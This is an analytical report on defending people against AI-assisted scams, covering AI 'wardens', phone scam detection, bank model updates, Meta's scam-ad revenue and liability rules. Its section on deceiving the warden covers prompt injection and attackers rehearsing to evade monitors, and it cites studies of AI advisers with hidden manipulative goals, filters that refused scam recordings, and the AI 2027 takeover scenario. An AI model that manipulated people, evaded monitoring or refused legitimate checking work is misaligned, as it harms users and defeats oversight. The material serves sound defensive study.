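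A larger study suggests that warnings could prevent most of an AI's manipulative influence if detection were perfect. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. For about half of them, the chat window labelled manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words on request and explained what the AI might be after. People with the labels moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the AI was promoting, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people without them.

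No real defender could copy that system, because the labels came from the attacker's own plan. Before writing each reply, the manipulative AI recorded the tactic it would use, and the interface displayed that record. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance.

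This seems to conflict with the success of wardens that saw only the text. But a warden can probably give useful advice without labelling the tactic correctly. "Stick to your calculation" protects an investor whether the adviser is using flattery, guilt or false authority. Smith and colleagues' study also included no honest adviser, so it doesn't show how often people would reject good advice because of a mistaken label.

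Vaguer warnings have worked poorly. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, and warning them that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Knowing that someone wants to change your mind is no reason to reject a good argument. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), based on two experiments with 2,012 people, concludes that disclosure labels like those in online shops are not enough to make an AI's sales tactics visible. Education may work better in politics, where *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some benefit.

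Repeating a warning throughout a conversation may also help, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group that includes members of the Korean National Police Agency, had 98 people listen to a simulated call from a fake prosecutor. One group received no help, and another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information. For the third group, an AI predicted at each stage what a scammer would say next. A correct prediction gives the target evidence that the call follows a script.

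Kim and colleagues conclude that the single warning was no better than none, while the predictions kept people suspicious. But their overall comparison appears to include the three stages before the single warning arrived. In the last two stages, after the warning, that group's average suspicion was 6.00 and 5.63, close to the 6.27 and 5.73 of the group with predictions and well above the 5.23 and 4.43 of the group without help. All participants knew the call might be a scam, and they rated their suspicion instead of deciding whether to pay.

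### Warnings on real phones

Something like a warden already runs on many phones. If a caller demands gift cards to complete a delivery, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* lists 12 countries where the feature works on Pixel phones and announces that it will extend to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States. It describes the feature as helping millions of users, a figure that counts the people who have it rather than the money it has saved them.

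The analysis runs on the phone itself, and Google doesn't keep the audio or a transcript. This matters because a warden has to read or hear every conversation, including the honest ones. Running on a phone also requires the defending model to be small, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this needn't be a serious handicap. They trained a 10.8-billion-parameter model on records of real scam calls, and it classified 98% of conversations correctly, compared with 90% for a version of GPT-4o without special training. Even a model with about 1 billion parameters reached 91% after the same training.

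The larger models' errors were nearly all false positives. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, missed almost no scams but flagged about two thirds of the genuine police calls. The specialised models had an easier task than they would in daily phone use, since every scam call in the test came from a fake prosecutor and every honest call was a real police summons. Still, a defender with the right examples can beat a more capable general model, as was also the case with voice detectors and payment monitoring.

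Some of Google's protections respond to what is happening on the phone, regardless of what the caller says. Google's *Android Security* describes blocking people from installing untrusted apps or switching off security settings during a call. In May 2025, Google (2025) announced a trial with the British banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut of a warning that appears when someone opens a banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller. A more persuasive caller can't hide the screen sharing from the phone, but he can still persuade the target to dismiss the warning.

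People in Taiwan can have suspicious messages checked on request. Yang (2023) reported in *gogolook launches a new messaging fraud prevention app* that the company behind Whoscall, a popular caller ID app, had launched a free AI tool called Message Checker. Users can now also submit screenshots or photographs of suspicious messages to Whoscall for a risk assessment. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) reports that people in Taiwan also ask ChatGPT and Gemini about such messages.

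There is no published measurement of how much fraud Message Checker prevents. The closest figure comes from the website KOCPC, which reports that scam calls and messages flagged through Whoscall in Taiwan fell by 37% in 2025. That could mean there were fewer scams, fewer people used the app, or scammers moved to channels it doesn't cover. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the company's annual report attributes the decline at least partly to government policies and cooperation with businesses.

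Tools of this kind also help only if the target is suspicious enough to ask, a weakness that a warden lacks. Someone who believes they have fallen in love has no reason to upload a screenshot. Automatic alerts avoid this problem in some cases. Taiwan's digital ministry, MODA, shares information on confirmed fraudulent websites with Whoscall, which warns users as soon as they open one. Such a list is very accurate, but it can't flag a site that nobody has reported yet.

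### Deceiving the warden

An AI that protects people from hostile messages has to read them, which gives the attacker a way to influence it. A language model takes in its instructions and the conversation it is checking as one stretch of text, so words in the conversation can change how the model behaves. Security researchers call a deliberate attempt to do this "prompt injection."

A deceived warden can do less damage than a deceived assistant that acts on the user's behalf, because the warden cannot send money or open files. It could still mislead users by failing to warn them, since people who trust a warden may take its silence to mean they are safe. Participants in the human study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, but nobody has tested whether people interpret its silence this way.

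The attacker doesn't need to manipulate the warden directly if the lies it tells the target also deceive the warden. In the human study, participants had read reliable facts about the funds and the candidates before the conversation began, so they could compare what they were told with those facts. A real investment scammer supplies the brochure, the website and the account statements, and a warden that can't check them against other sources has to judge a consistent set of forgeries by style alone.

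Subtle tactics are also harder to detect than crude ones. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) tested older language models on 23 persuasion techniques. The models recognised appeals to fear and authority reliably, but did very badly on distraction and attacks on someone's reputation. Many wardens also look for fear and urgency, so a calm, friendly attacker would give them less to detect.

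How the defender sets up its AI can matter more than which AI it chooses. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested email agents, which decide without human help whether to follow the links in a message. Each of eleven models judged 2,000 artificial emails, half of them phishing, under each of ten sets of standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini missed from under 1% to 97% of the phishing emails, depending only on its instructions.

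Caution alone did not solve the problem, because models given the most cautious instructions missed an average of only 7% of phishing but blocked 57% of honest mail. When the instructions stressed efficiency, as a company might easily choose for an office assistant, the models missed an average of 55% of phishing.

With better instructions, GPT-4o-mini went from being the weakest detector on average to a good one, catching 93.7% of phishing and blocking 3.8% of honest mail. But Litvak found that it caught only 30.1% of 73 phishing emails that happened to pass the check those instructions relied on. It also blocked 72% of another 100 honest emails, which were less tidy than those in the main test. The first two figures alone would therefore have misled a defender about both kinds of error. Litvak recommends giving the agents access to outside records so they don't have to rely on the message's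 contents.

A defending model can also fail because of its own safety rules. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026), a study of 100 calls, content filters made models refuse to process recordings that contained swearing, intimidation or people posing as police. Real scams often contain these, so the models refused the calls that most needed checking. Transcripts of the calls gave much better results.

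### Attackers who prepare and targets who stop listening

Nobody has yet tested a warden against an attacker that knows about it. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiments, the attacker wasn't told about the warden and couldn't see its notes, so it had no reason to soften its tone, and it never tried to talk the target out of a warning. Real scammers do both. Kim and colleagues point out that a fake prosecutor can respond to a warning with legal threats and forged court documents, and British scammers already coach their victims on what to tell the bank.

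An attacker could also rehearse. If millions of people use the same warden, a criminal group can install a copy and find out in private which approaches it lets pass. Keeping the notes secret during a real conversation doesn't prevent this. Defenders could make rehearsal less useful by updating wardens often or giving different people different ones, but neither idea has been tested.

An attacker would have to give up pressure and flattery to avoid the warden's notice, and might lose some persuasive power as a result. The loss may be small, because the political experiments found that AI persuades mainly by supplying facts and apparent facts. *Just the Facts* found the same for conspiracy beliefs, where the AI became much less persuasive only when the researchers stopped it from using evidence. A polite attacker with a long list of plausible claims would show a warden few signs of manipulation,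 although a warden that could look things up could still check the claims.

A convincing test would let the attacker practise against the warden, measure the attacker's success on new people, let the defenders improve the warden, and repeat the cycle several times. That would show how quickly each side recovers. The existing studies show only how a new defence performs before attackers have adapted to it.

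The conversations in these studies were also short. A romance scam lasts weeks or months, which would give a warden far more text to analyze. But by the time anyone mentions money, the target may trust the scammer more than the software, as British banks found with their on-screen warnings.

People may also learn to ignore a warden that is often wrong. At the false-alarm rate in the AI Watchdog study, someone who received 28 chatbot replies a day would see about 1,500 false alarms a year. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to a security warning each time it appeared, though changing its appearance slowed the decline. Every warden experiment so far has taken place in a single sitting, so researchers could not observe whether people start to ignore a warden over time.

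A warden, however effective, protects only the people who use one. In the illustrative campaign, 1,000 people tried to pay. If a fifth of them had used wardens that halved their compliance, 900 would still have tried, and the loss would have fallen only from $1,000,000 to $900,000. The people without wardens may also be those who most need them. In the AI Watchdog study, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow manipulative suggestions and less likely to report noticing any manipulation, though the study measured trust only afterwards.

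Default settings probably affect coverage more than model quality does. Google's *Use Scam Detection* says that its call warnings are off until the user turns them on. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, was considering having telephone companies show a warning beside the number of any reported scam caller, with no app to download. An honest caller wrongly marked as a scammer would have no way of knowing why nobody answered, and Tang said the government would also have to consider remedies for people who were wrongly marked.

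## Who deploys the defences, and how fast

Banks across the eurozone had to start checking payees' names about five years after the largest British banks did. The check needs no AI, so the delay can't be due to whether attackers or defenders had the better model. A defence protects people only when a company installs it, pays for it and keeps it up to date. Companies differ widely in how quickly they do this and in what they gain from it.

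### From a new tactic to a working countermeasure

When criminals find a tactic that a bank's fraud model misses, the bank goes through roughly six stages before the model catches it. The times below are hypothetical.

| Stage | Days | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 | Victims have to realise what happened and report it |
| Label | 14 | Investigators confirm which payments belonged to the scam |
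| Retrain | 2 | The model learns from the new examples |
| Test | 10 | Staff check how many honest payments the new version would stop |
| Approve | 21 | Risk and compliance staff review the change |
| Roll out | 14 | The bank tries it on a few customers, then on everyone |

In this example, the tactic works for 91 days. A far more capable AI might cut retraining from two days to two hours, but the tactic would still work for 89 days. AI could save more time in the early stages, for instance by grouping similar complaints so that investigators spot the pattern sooner. Halving the length of the first two stages would save 22 days.

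A bank learns about a new scam mainly from its victims, so it must choose between deploying a retrained model after limited testing and waiting for more cases. Suppose it has 20 confirmed cases and the model catches 18 of them. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If the model caught 90 out of 100, the range would narrow to between 82% and 95%, but the bank would have had to wait for 80 more cases.

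Banks could update their defences faster by letting models retrain themselves on each day's cases. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, describe workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. None of the 13 lets a model keep learning by itself after deployment, because they want models to stay stable and auditable. A model that learned from every payment could also be manipulated, since a criminal could send small, harmless sums to a mule account until the model treated the account as safe.

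Approval is slow partly because supervisors want a proper check. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), who sits on the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), expects risk staff to assess important uses of AI independently and managers to keep monitoring them after launch. He also criticised banks that split responsibility between IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions, with nobody clearly accountable. A bank organised like that could be slow to change a model and still fail to check it properly. Machado reported that more than 85% of the large banks under ECB supervision use AI, but this covers any use, including contract review and customer support, so it doesn't show how quickly banks can respond to a new scam.

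A scammer who writes with a language model can switch to another one in a day. He needs nobody's approval, and he doesn't have to test for false positives because a failed message does him almost no harm. But a new model changes only the wording, the voice or the face. He still needs accounts to receive the money and phone numbers to call from, which are no easier to get than before. Fast switching is a serious problem for detectors of cloned voices and machine-written text, and a much smaller one for payee checks and payment monitoring. Even before its new detection model is ready, a bank can block an account that several victims have named.

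### Organisations that adopt security late

Many organisations are much slower than this. In the British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

Their main example is Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. In March 2017 the developers of some widely used web software announced a serious flaw, and the American government alerted Equifax. Staff started installing the fix immediately and finished within days, but they missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and took records relating to about 148 million Americans. Equifax didn't notice until 30 July. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic updates and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not acted on either in time.

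An AI that wrote fixes faster would not have helped, since the fix already existed. Murphy and Stone think that an AI that kept track of the company's systems could have found the forgotten application. But someone has to adapt such a tool to each company's systems, which can take months or longer and needs staff that many companies lack. Companies also tend to raise security spending only after an attack. If attackers hit many companies at once, there may not be enough specialists to hire.

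This evidence comes from hacking, but some defences against fraud are much easier to adopt. A rule that staff must call suppliers back to confirm any change of bank details needs no new software. But a small company that has never paid a fake invoice may not think to introduce such a rule.

Companies may also underinvest in defences because much of the harm falls on other people. Equifax paid at least $380 million in compensation, but Murphy and Stone note that when criminals misuse personal data a company held, the company rarely bears the full cost.

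### Scam advertisements and the revenue they bring

Unlike Equifax, which had nothing to gain from the attack, an online platform can make money from an attacker who buys advertisements to reach targets. The most detailed evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in articles from November and December 2025, collected on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

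In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that about 10% of the year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. A narrower estimate put annual revenue from advertisements with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the first estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate advertisements. He declined to give an updated figure.

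Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud. Of every 20 advertisers at exactly 95%, 19 are fraudulent and one is honest, so the threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser does as much harm as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place. A wrongful ban can badly hurt a small shop, so some caution is reasonable, but one fraudulent advertiser can take many people's savings.

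Suspicious advertisers who fell below the threshold had to pay more to win ad auctions. Stone said that in tests of this penalty, scam reports fell and revenue dipped slightly. The higher price also means that Meta earns more from each suspicious ad it still sells.

According to the documents, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 couldn't take action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, while Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk.

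Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers suggests that its priorities mattered more than its technology. In 2024 about 19% of its revenue from China came from ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

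Meta could also have checked the identity of every advertiser. Its staff thought they could introduce these checks in any country in less than six weeks. They estimated that doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue, or $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. In Taiwan and Singapore, where the law requires such checks, Meta found in tests that the checks immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29%. But its system showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead, which recovered much of the lost revenue.

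Taiwan got Meta to cooperate by threatening to fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit there. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that investment scam advertisements had since fallen by 96% and those impersonating people by 94%. Those figures are much larger than Meta's 29%, probably because they cover only certain kinds of scam, and because Taiwan also scans Meta's advertisements with its own AI and collects reports from the public.

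Identity checks also have to cover the routes scammers use. In November 2025 Horwitz rented advertising accounts through intermediaries, for a signup fee of $30 or less each, and ran advertisements suggesting a return of 10% a week, which appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people. Meta's AI tool offered him ten more enticing versions. Meta's system did not let him advertise in Taiwan or Singapore.

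Meta has since expanded its checks, announcing in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% (Meta, 2026). Asked why it wasn't aiming for 100%, Meta told The Record that verification works best as part of a "risk-based approach". The other 10% would amount to roughly $20 billion a year at 2025 revenue. Meta says this money will come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop, so scammers would have good reason to pose as one. Meta also says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the advertisements Meta removed, so it doesn't show how many it missed.

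Regulators want Meta to do more about scam ads. Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia* describes a lawsuit in which Rhode Island's attorney general accuses Meta of knowingly profiting from scams. Meta says the case ignores the full range of its work against scams. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that the Commission says Meta listed scam advertising as a risk in four successive annual assessments while the risk stayed about the same.

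Meta rejects the findings and can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine Meta up to 6% of annual revenue. On 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion, a much stronger incentive than the $1 billion Meta's staff had expected.

### Who bears the loss

Making a company pay the victims also changes its incentives. Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. In the first 15 months, victims got back 89% of the losses that the rules covered, according to UK Finance. They got back only 61% of all authorised fraud losses in 2025, because the rules leave out some payments, such as transfers abroad. Paying half gives the receiving bank a reason to look for scammers among its own customers, which may help explain why the firms with the worst records for receiving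 scam money improved most.

Platforms and telephone companies pay nothing under these rules. Most authorised fraud cases start online, but they account for only 32% of losses. Far fewer start by phone or text message, but these account for 28% of losses because the average loss is larger, at about £3,800 compared with £1,100 for online cases. UK Finance wants both industries to contribute. This would save money for the banks it represents, but a platform that bears none of the cost does have less reason to turn away a scammer who pays for advertising. Critics cited by The Record say the fraud strategy that the British government published in March 2026 places no substantial obligations on the companies best able to stop the fraud.

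Meta's staff calculated that rules making it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion. That is almost as much as their highest estimate of the first-year cost of verifying every advertiser worldwide, about $9.9 billion. Liability might therefore make verification financially worthwhile for Meta, though the two estimates may cover different periods.

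Under a deal European Union negotiators reached in November 2025, a platform that leaves fraudulent content online after a warning will have to repay banks that reimburse the victims. A bank will have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as that bank. Compromise texts had appeared by June 2026, according to Finextra Research's *The European Fraud Insights report 2026* (2026). The rules don't apply yet, so nobody can measure their effect.

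Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, is designed to cover banks, telephone companies and digital platforms. Once the government designates an industry, its companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and victims can seek compensation from a company that fails to do so. There is no good evidence yet of the framework's effect on losses. Unlike the British rules, it can make the company that carried a scam advertisement liable. But victims may have to show that a company failed in its duties, while most British victims get their money back without having to show that the bank did anything wrong.

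### A head start for defenders

AI companies can give defenders extra time by letting them use a powerful model before attackers can. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the other version, Claude Mythos 5.2, which should help them with legitimate work that Fable's safeguards might block.

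This arrangement probably does little against fraud. Mythos and Fable share the same underlying model, and the extra safeguards concern hacking and biology, so both versions are presumably about equally good at writing persuasive messages. A bank's security team may benefit from Mythos, but its fraud team gets no obvious lead over a scammer who uses Fable.

The AI company also decides which defenders get access first. In May 2026 large American banks had early access to an earlier Mythos model and were rushing to fix weaknesses in their systems, while banks in the euro area had no access, according to Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Frank Elderson of the ECB told the European banks that lack of access was no excuse for inaction. On 7 July the ECB wrote to them asking for action plans by 31 October, according to the Austrian regulator FMA's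 *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). That deadline was more than five months after Elderson's warning, though banks were free to act sooner.

Open-weight models catch up with the best public models in about three months, or six to seven in hacking, which limits how long a head start can last. The hypothetical bank that took 91 days to deal with a new tactic would barely be ready after three months, even if it had access from the first day and started at once.

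### Resilience or restriction

People who agree that criminals will misuse AI still disagree about whether governments should restrict powerful models to gain time. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the priority should be resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They are replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is an abnormal technology because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. He thinks this can justify extraordinary measures, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

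Kapoor and Narayanan compare restricting access to AI with controlling nuclear weapons, which is somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the main techniques are widely known and competitors catch up within months. To keep a capability away from criminals, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps ordinary access to commercial ones. That would burden many honest users, and a discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat the restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have long been freely available and came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

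Kapoor and Narayanan admit that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Their wider argument, that AI will change the job market gradually, depends on organisations being slow to adopt it, and that slowness also leaves defenders exposed. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

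Delaying attackers by a few months could matter a good deal. If attackers get a new AI capability after three months and defenders need 12 to adopt a countermeasure, people are exposed for nine months. A restriction that held attackers back for another six months would cut that to three, provided defenders didn't slow down. Getting defenders ready in six months instead of 12 would achieve the same. It is probably easier for a government to make a few AI companies delay a release than to get thousands of banks, platforms and small businesses to adopt defences faster.

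For mass fraud, however, much of the opportunity to restrict models has passed. Criminals can already download models that can keep up a friendly conversation for a week, and no law can recall every copy. If more capable models are only slightly more persuasive, holding them back would also do little to reduce the share of targets who comply. Restriction could help more against frauds that open-weight models can't yet carry out reliably, which may include deceptions that run for months without human help.

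Resilience needs money from legislatures and cooperation between many agencies and companies, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American federal government is poor at organising this. One of the few federal efforts they mention is a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination on cybersecurity.

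## Whether superior intelligence alone decides the outcome

Some people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, think a sufficiently intelligent attacker could get round any defence. If they are right, filters, payment checks and wardens matter only while the attacker isn't much more capable than the defender, and money spent on resilience is wasted after that.

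### Three versions of the claim

The strongest claim is that the smarter side always wins, so even a small lead in intelligence would outweigh better records, more money and the power to refuse a payment. A more cautious version is that the smarter side wins once the gap is large enough, but a defender who is only a little behind may hold out. Other people see intelligence as one advantage among several, and expect a defender with enough other advantages to win at any gap likely to arise.

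The claim that superior intelligence alone decides the outcome is already hard to defend. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall a time when 15-year-olds could take major online shops and search engines offline. The teenagers were surely no more intelligent than the companies' engineers, who hadn't yet built defences against that kind of attack. Small models have also beaten larger ones at recognising scam calls, and checking an invoice against a list of the supplier's known account numbers exposes a forgery that could deceive even the most intelligent reader.

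Choosing between the other two versions is much harder, because both predict that defenders will do fairly well at the gaps researchers have tested. Their predictions differ at larger gaps.

### Turning a gap into a probability

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, predicts results from the difference between two ratings. For an attacker rated A and a defender rated D, and ignoring draws, it gives

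P(defender wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − D)/400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. If the attacker is 10 points ahead, the defender still wins 49% of the time, so a small lead barely changes the odds. If the attacker is 400 points ahead, the defender wins about 9% of the time.

However, a chess rating measures skill at chess, while the capability gap is a difference in general ability, only some of which may help with deceiving people. If a quarter of an attacker's 400-point lead carries over to deception, the effective gap is 100 points and the defender wins 36% of the time. A forecast therefore depends as much on that share as on the size of the gap.

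Chess players also start with equal pieces, but in fraud only the bank can delay the other side, by holding up the scammer's payment. Suppose advantages of this kind are worth 300 points to a defender, however capable the attacker is. The table gives the defender's chance of winning under three assumptions about how much of the attacker's lead carries over.

| Attacker's lead in general ability | All of it carries over | A quarter carries over | A quarter carries over, up to a limit of 200 points |
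|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 400 points | 36% | 76% | 76% |
| 1,200 points | 0.6% | 50% | 64% |
| 4,000 points | Almost 0% | 2% | 64% |

The cautious version of the claim is that if any fixed share of the attacker's lead in intelligence carries over to persuasion and fraud, however small, the attacker wins almost every time once the lead is big enough. The defender keeps a good chance at every gap only if the benefit of extra intelligence levels off, as in the last column. The last two columns are identical at a lead of 400 points, so an experiment at that gap couldn't distinguish between them.

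There is some reason to expect a limit on how much intelligence helps an attacker persuade someone in a short conversation. In the early experiments on political messages, larger models stopped becoming more persuasive once they could write a clear message on the right subject. Extra intelligence also can't give a scammer control of a supplier's phone. But those experiments don't show where the limit lies for a deception that lasts months, or whether a much more capable AI would find new methods of influence.

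### What a warden is worth in points

The warden experiments allow a rough estimate of how much capability matters, because Wachowiak and colleagues varied the defender while keeping the attacker the same. The Elo formula can run backwards, from a success rate to a gap:

attacker's lead = 400 × log10(success rate ÷ failure rate)

Without a warden, the simulated attackers succeeded 34.7% of the time, which puts them about 110 points below their targets. A weak warden reduced their success rate to 13.5%, or 323 points below, a drop of about 213 points. A warden as capable as the attacker reduced it to 10.8%, a further drop of about 44 points. Measured in points, adding a weak warden had nearly five times as much effect in these simulations as making the warden as capable as the attacker.

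The second figure is uncertain because the difference between weak and strong wardens was only moderately significant. Its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to about 80 points. The averages also combine 14 very different scenarios, in which attackers facing no warden succeeded anywhere from less than 10% to more than 90% of the time. In the experiment with people, the same calculation puts the warden's effect at about 255 points.

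The study doesn't give the gap in general ability on the same scale, so we can't calculate from it what share carries over. If the weakest and strongest models in a family were 200 points apart in general ability, for example, 44 points would mean 22% of the gap carried over.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran a harder test that mixed model families. They chose the three most effective attackers (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4) and the three most easily influenced targets, then compared the weakest wardens from all seven families. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B struck the best balance between stopping attackers and leaving honest advice alone. Gemma 3 4B is an open-weight Google model with only 4 billion parameters and is about a year older than GPT-5.4.

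So a defender can still help when it is about a year behind and runs a very small model, which is encouraging for software on an ordinary phone. But the targets were simulated, and the attackers didn't know a warden was there. A year's lag is also far smaller than the gaps that concern people who worry about superintelligence.

### How several modest defences add up

The Elo formula models the contest as a single game, but a scam has to succeed at several steps. If better AI let the criminals in the illustrative campaign make ten times as many attempts and raised the compliance rate 2.5-fold, the loss would be 25 times as large.

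| Step | Original campaign | Stronger attack, old defences | Stronger attack, better defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share reaching a person | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Compliance rate | 1% | 2.5% | 0.89% |
| Share of payments that go through | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| Average sum | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Loss | $1,000,000 | $25,000,000 | $992,000 |

In the last column, defenders cut the share of messages reaching people fivefold, compliance 2.8-fold and completed payments 1.8-fold. Together these cuts amount to a 25.2-fold reduction, which slightly more than cancels the attackers' gains without any defender having to become 25 times better.

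Each improvement is within the range of what defenders have achieved somewhere. The filter has to stop 98% of messages instead of 90%. Compliance has to fall 2.8-fold, which is the average reduction wardens produced in the simulations. Banks have to stop 72% of payments. British banks already stop 70% of unauthorised fraud, though authorised fraud is harder for them to stop.

The compliance figure is the most optimistic of the three. Among people, wardens reduced attackers' success only 2.2-fold, which would put the loss at about $1.3 million. If only a fifth of targets used a warden, the loss would be about $2.4 million, even if the warden were as effective as in the simulations.

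A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes every attempt has to pass all three defences. Suppose the attacker finds a route around them, perhaps by using a trusted friend's stolen account to request cash in an app that no warden reads. If 1% of attempts take this route, the message reaches 100,000 people, 2,500 comply and every payment goes through. The criminals make $5 million from those attempts and less than $1 million from the other 99%. Improving the three defences further would barely change the total.

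​

Extra intelligence may help an attacker most in finding new routes, because a new route can bypass several defences at once, while a more persuasive conversation improves the odds at only one step. This is probably the best argument for the cautious version of the claim. Defenders can respond by putting at least one check at a point every route has to pass through, but routes end in different places, as Singapore's gold scams showed.

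### When both sides invest more

If AI helps both sides, each can search harder for weak points. The finding that such growth can favour attackers at first and defenders eventually comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. In their model of hacking, a system contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, independently and at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so on average

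usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable ones. That figure rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. An attacker that works twice as hard as the defender does better until the defender has found them all. For example, it has five usable flaws when the defender has found five. But once the defender has found all ten, the attacker has none, however capable it is.

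Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern. First, a defender can hold any point of attack it fully covers. Second, the defender can eventually cover every point. Third, the attacker can profit from gaps until then. Fourth, the attack as a whole succeeds to some extent if it succeeds at any one point, and fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way in large numbers. If each interceptor stops its target 90% of the time, then on average one missile gets through when each side has ten, and 100 get through when each side has a thousand. The damage therefore grows as both sides invest more.

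Defending against mass messaging looks more like missile defence than like patching software, because a filter that stops 98% of messages still lets through twice as many when the volume doubles. Defenders can tighten the filter only so far, since a stricter filter also blocks more honest messages. A company can guard its outgoing payments more easily than its incoming messages, because it can list everyone it pays but not every story a stranger might tell.

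The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. In practice, banks introduce flaws when they launch products and hire staff, so defenders have to find flaws faster than the banks create them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders benefit when both sides tend to find the same flaws. A bank that tests its controls with the same model criminals use may discover many of their tricks first. A far more capable attacker would presumably find tricks the bank's model never suggests, so a wide gap in capability could hurt defenders even if they test thoroughly.

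### A slightly weaker AI on each person's side

The best-known recent argument about these questions began with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, a company called OpenBrain builds misaligned superintelligent AI, meaning its goals conflict with what people want. Corporate and political leaders trust it anyway, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

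Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with protective equipment.

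To counter persuasion, Buterin wants people to use more varied sources of information and to have a loyal AI that runs on their own device. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by an analyser only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. He mentions Taiwan's Message Checker as an early example. He doubts that everyone could have such an AI in time, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and key company staff, whose decisions matter most.

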